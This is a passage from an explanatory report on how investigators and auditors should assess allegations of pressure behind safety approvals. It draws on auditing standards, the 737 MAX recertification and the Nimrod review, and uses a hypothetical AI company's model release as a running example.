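Investigators often also label each allegation. "Substantiated" normally means that, on the evidence, the allegation is more likely than not to be true. "Unsubstantiated" is less clear, because some offices use it both when the evidence points against an allegation and when there is hardly any evidence. It is better to use "unsubstantiated" only for allegations that were properly tested and failed, and "inconclusive" when the evidence was too thin. At Larkfield, the first two claims are substantiated and the last two are inconclusive. If an office's rules allow only two labels, the investigator can add a sentence explaining whether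 "unsubstantiated" means that the evidence pointed against the allegation or that there was too little of it.

Before publishing, the investigator should show the relevant passages to anyone criticised in the report and print their replies. If a reply leads to a change, the investigator should keep the earlier draft, because a later reader may want to know who softened the wording and why.

### The auditor's four opinions

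When a company's books are incomplete, financial auditors report on it by choosing one of four standard opinions. *AS 3101*, a standard from the American board that oversees company auditors (PCAOB), allows a clean, or "unqualified", opinion only if the auditor has carried out a proper audit and concluded that the accounts are fair, so finding no errors is not enough.

IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of the international standard, gives two grounds for any other opinion. Either the auditor concludes that the accounts contain an error large enough to matter, or can't get enough evidence to rule one out. According to the New Zealand standard-setter XRB, the choice of opinion also depends on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

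| | The problem affects one part | The problem affects the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a serious error | Qualified: sound except for this part | Adverse: not sound |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified: sound except for what this part may hide | Disclaimer: no opinion |

To use these opinions for a safety approval, the auditor needs a specific statement to judge, such as "Larkfield approved this model in line with version 4 of its framework". Larkfield would get an adverse opinion, because the released model needed safeguards that it didn't have. If later tests had put version 9 well below the threshold, and the only problem had been that nobody recorded why it needed no new tests, a qualified opinion would have been enough. If Larkfield had refused to hand over its test logs, the auditor should have disclaimed an opinion.

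The American rules on these opinions, in PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), include several details worth copying. A qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" is not forceful enough. The exception must also describe what could be wrong with the accounts, not just what the auditor couldn't do. Under the same rule, a report on a safety approval would say "except that managers may have overruled objections at four meetings without minutes" rather than "except for the missing minutes".

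When the client itself seriously restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. But an auditor who believes the accounts are wrong can't use a disclaimer to avoid saying so. After disclaiming, the auditor can't give favourable opinions on individual items, because readers would remember those and overlook the disclaimer.

The PCAOB also distinguishes evidence that doesn't exist yet from evidence that the auditor can't get, for example because the company's retention policy destroyed it. Only the second kind limits the audit. An auditor can give a clean opinion on how officials assessed the risk of a reactor accident in 2040, even though nobody knows whether one will happen, but not if the records of the assessment are gone.

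Under the board's rules, an auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the work they did, because a long list can look like reassurance. This rule suits safety approvals less well, because readers of an inquiry into pressure need to know where the investigators looked to judge what finding nothing means. The report can open with the disclaimer and list the searches in an appendix, with the gaps noted beside each one.

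### When "no evidence of pressure" misleads

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an operator pressured the signer, and that a search never turns up evidence of pressure when there was none. If a search would find evidence in 80% of pressured cases, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If the records are so thin that a search would find evidence in only 5% of pressured cases, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 19%. In either case, an investigator could truthfully write "we found no evidence of pressure", and most readers would take it as a clearance.

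The GAO avoided this trap over Davis-Besse when it reported that the NRC's records neither supported nor refuted the agency's denial. An investigator with a thin record could use wording like this:

> We could not determine whether the company put undue pressure on the official who signed this approval. The file contains no notes of the three meetings before the decision, and the agency deleted the messages from that week. We interviewed six of the nine people who attended. The evidence does not show pressure, but pressure could easily have left no trace in the remaining records, so we do not conclude that the approval was free of it.

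The details in the middle help a reader judge how serious the gaps are and decide whom to ask next. If someone refused an interview, the report should list the refusal as one of the reasons.

A thorough search supports a stronger conclusion. If investigators read every message sent between the test results and the signature, and interviewed all nine people in private, they can say that pressure would probably have left traces and that they found none. Using the cautious wording in that case would be unfair to the signer.

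### What can happen to the approval

The investigator usually reports the finding, and the regulator, the company or a court then decides what to do about the approval.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it in place | Independent evidence already shows that the product is safe enough | Staff may conclude that pressure has no consequences |
| Add conditions | The doubt concerns one part or one use | Somebody must check that the operator keeps to them |
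| Repeat the safety review | The doubt covers the whole assessment, and waiting is fairly safe | The new reviewers may have to rely on the same evidence |
| Suspend it | A serious defect could do harm before a new review ends | People lose a product that may be safe |
| Withdraw it | The product fails the safety standard | A sound product may never return if the decision is wrong |

American judges make a similar choice when they find fault with an agency's decision. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a case about the fees the NRC charges, an appeals court said that judges could send a decision back to the agency without cancelling it. The court said they should weigh how much doubt the flaw casts on the decision against the disruption that cancelling it would cause.

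An approval may not need to be withdrawn even if pressure is proven, because the signer may have given in to pressure to approve a safe aircraft a week early. The organisation should discipline the person who applied the pressure whether or not it withdraws the approval, and it can handle that separately.

### When a second review is worth its cost

A regulator can decide whether to repeat a review before anyone has proved pressure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an operator pressured the signer. A serious defect exists in 15% of pressured approvals and 2% of others. The chance of a defect is then

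0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

If a defect would cost 1,000 units, the expected loss is 46 units. A new review costs 30 units. If the review would certainly catch a defect in time, and fixing it costs little, the review saves 46 units on average and is worth doing. If it would catch only half of defects, it saves 23 units on average, which is less than it costs. It breaks even if it catches about 65% of defects.

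These invented figures also show how much the evidence of pressure matters.

| Chance of pressure | Chance of a defect | Average saving if the review catches every defect | Average saving if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 27 | 13 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 46 | 23 |
| 50% | 8.5% | 85 | 43 |
| 100% | 15% | 150 | 75 |

A perfect review is worth 30 units once the chance of pressure passes about 8%. That is well below what an investigator needs for a finding of misconduct, so a regulator can reasonably order a new review while the allegation of pressure is still inconclusive. A review that catches half of defects is worth 30 units once the chance of pressure reaches about 31%.

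Improving the review may cost less than investigating the pressure further. A second team that reads the same file and trusts the operator's test results could miss the same defects as the first. If spending 10 more units on independent tests raised the share of defects caught from 50% to 90%, the review would cost 40 units and save about 41.

Whether to suspend the approval during the review is a separate decision. If the 46 units of expected loss are spread evenly over ten years, only 2.3 of them fall within a six-month review, so a suspension that caused a larger loss than that would not be worthwhile. The answer changes if the harm is likely to come early or would be irreversible. For example, an AI company can't recall a model that others have already downloaded, though it can switch off one that it runs on its own computers.

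### How regulators repeated the work on the 737 MAX

The largest recent example of re-performance followed two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after the second crash came less than five months after the first.

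Boeing redesigned the software and ran most of the tests, but the FAA (2020) kept every decision about whether the MCAS changes met its rules, instead of letting Boeing's own signers make some of them. More than 40 staff worked on the review full time, and it took over 60,000 hours. They spent about 50 of those hours on the FAA's own flight and simulator tests, and also analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing. The FAA therefore redid far more of the judgements than of the measurements.

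The FAA also set up a board of experts who had taken no part in the original certification, some from other agencies such as NASA. FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) reports that the board worked separately from the FAA office that oversees Boeing and made its approval conditional on 11 further actions. One was an analysis of what would happen if the spoilers, the panels on the wing that reduce lift, failed together with the system that moves the tail.

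The board still relied on material from Boeing and on Boeing's engineering simulator. The simulator did not move and could not reproduce the force a pilot needs to adjust the tail by hand with the trim wheel. Boeing later supplied flight test data and analysis on that force, and the board accepted them.

During the original design work, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed MCAS activating repeatedly by mistake and considered that no worse than a single activation. When the board's pilots tested this, they found that keeping control took considerable attention and constant corrections. The test showed that the earlier judgement was wrong, but not whether anyone had pressured the engineers who made it.

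### What European regulators checked for themselves

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had accepted the original 737 MAX after focusing on features that others had pointed out as new. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS as new or critical. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Patrick Ky, the agency's head, told the European Parliament an agreement with the United States had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA approved.

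This time, EASA made its own design review a condition of letting the aircraft fly. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* reports that EASA set this and three other conditions in the days after the grounding. Setting the conditions so early made it harder to relax them later to suit the results.

EASA's pilots made their own test flights and confirmed that the aircraft stays stable without MCAS. They also flew some of Boeing's failure scenarios in a simulator, and the outcomes did not always match those in Boeing's documents. EASA found no unsafe condition in these discrepancies, but it required Boeing to improve the process that led to them. For one type of failure, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic had limited its access to the simulator.

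The second review found problems beyond the one that caused the crashes. A fault in the flight control computer could have moved the tail and left the pilots little time to respond. Damage to one bundle of wires could also have moved the tail. Boeing changed the software and separated the wires. EASA banned the aircraft from routes that need exceptionally precise navigation, because EASA's tests did not fully show that the aircraft could fly them safely after a sensor failure.

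The published accounts differ on who found the wiring problem. The FAA says it evaluated Boeing's own finding that the wires broke the rules, while EASA says its own review identified the risk. Both may be accurate if several teams noticed the problem at about the same time. A dated log of findings would show who found it first.

Ky said EASA had worked "without any economic or political pressure". A later investigator would need the agency's records to check this, just as they would for the first approval.

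### Why the second approval does not clear the first

The regulators who cleared the 737 MAX in 2020 and 2021 approved a changed aircraft, with new software and wiring, along with new pilot training, so their decision can't vindicate the people who approved the original. Even if a later review had found the original design safe, that would not have shown why those people approved it.

The defects also don't prove that anyone pressured those signers. EASA traced the MCAS design to weaknesses in how Boeing assessed safety and documented its assumptions about pilots. It found similar weaknesses elsewhere in Boeing's work and concluded that MCAS was "not an isolated case". Long-standing bad habits could explain this pattern as easily as pressure over one product.

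Evidence about pressure in the Boeing 737 MAX's first approval came from people who examined that approval. An international panel reviewed it in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). A House committee investigated separately and concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing, and that pressure over schedules, costs and production at the company had further compromised safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). If a regulator responds to an allegation of pressure only by ordering a new safety review, the product will be safer, but the people who applied the pressure will still be there for the next approval.

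### The record a future approval should leave

Later investigators would have much less to reconstruct if every approval left a short record with five entries. At an AI company, the signer and the operator belong to the same organisation, so the entry on contacts should cover anyone responsible for the launch date, sales or budget.

| Entry | What it should contain | What it would have exposed at Larkfield |
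|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the signer approved, for which uses, on what conditions and under which version of the rules | That version 4 of the framework applied, with its 50% threshold |
| Signer | Name, role and time of signature, and anyone who declined to sign first | Little, because the file already had the chief executive's signature |
| Evidence | The exact versions of the product and the reports, and any change to the tests after the first results | The 20 deleted tasks, and the release of version 9 after tests on version 7 |
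| Contacts | The date, people and subject of each contact with the operator about the approval | The head of product's call on May 18 |
| Objections | Each one in the objector's own words, the answer, and whether the objector accepts it | Two objections without an answer, and one that a tester withdrew after the call |

Someone should complete and date all five entries before the release, even if the release is only for use inside the company. The NRC's reasons for the Davis-Besse delay would not have qualified because they took a year to appear. To prevent backdating, the approver can send a hash of the finished record to a regulator or outside auditor, who can later confirm that nobody has altered the record. Staff can add forgotten details later if they date each addition.

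Most of this could fit on two or three pages. The FDA has already accepted that its files should document meetings with companies, but the Energy Department has been cutting its record-keeping duties.

### The Nimrod's safety case

A complete record can still be worthless. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. It had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. On September 2, 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

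Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints his summary. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that probably killed the crew, and did not disclose the scale of this when it handed over the work. The defence ministry's team later classed the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without having read any of BAE's reports.

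The five entries would have caught only part of this. The file would have had a decision, a signer and a long list of evidence. There might have been no objections to record, because most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed.

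Each signer should state which documents they personally read and what they checked. QinetiQ's representative would then have had to admit to reading nothing or lie. The first page should also give the number of hazards still open and name the worst ones. An auditor would still need to test a few of the technical arguments, because Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance.

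The part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% over five years, and *The Nimrod Review* describes how financial targets displaced safety as a priority. The log of contacts would probably have shown nothing unusual, because the pressure came from these targets rather than a phone call. An investigator would find that kind of pressure in budgets and staffing figures.

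Nimrod is not a reason to abandon safety cases. Wilkinson thought the safety researcher Nancy Leveson had given too much attention to this one well-known failure in her paper, and had not shown that safety cases don't work (*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*). Haddon-Cave himself called them invaluable, but he wanted them to be shorter, written by the people responsible for the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The British military's manual on safety cases, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, now uses Nimrod to teach the common mistakes.

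### Will people stop talking openly?

If officials know somebody is writing everything down, they may be less candid or move the real discussion to a corridor. The remark at Idaho National Laboratory about avoiding AI transcription suggests that some people already think this way.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed decided to publish them after five years. In 2008 Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after this change. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that inexperienced members conformed more but also came better prepared, and their measure of influence suggested that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.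 Safety reviewers may react differently, but losing open disagreement would be especially harmful in their work.

The five entries avoid some of this problem because they don't include a transcript, so reviewers can think aloud and change their minds without being recorded. They have to write down only the objections they still hold when the signer decides and those they withdrew after contact with the operator. If the withdrawn objections weren't recorded, an operator who pressured a reviewer into dropping one would also have removed the evidence of that pressure.

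An organization can also keep a record without publishing it. American agencies can generally withhold internal advice from public records requests for 25 years to protect frank discussion, but their inspectors general can still read it. An AI company could similarly keep objectors' names from the public and show them to its auditor.

Some people will still take sensitive conversations off the record, which at present often breaks no rule. If the rules required a log of every contact about an approval, an unlogged call would itself be a breach. The investigator could look for such calls by comparing the log with the operator's phone records and calendars.
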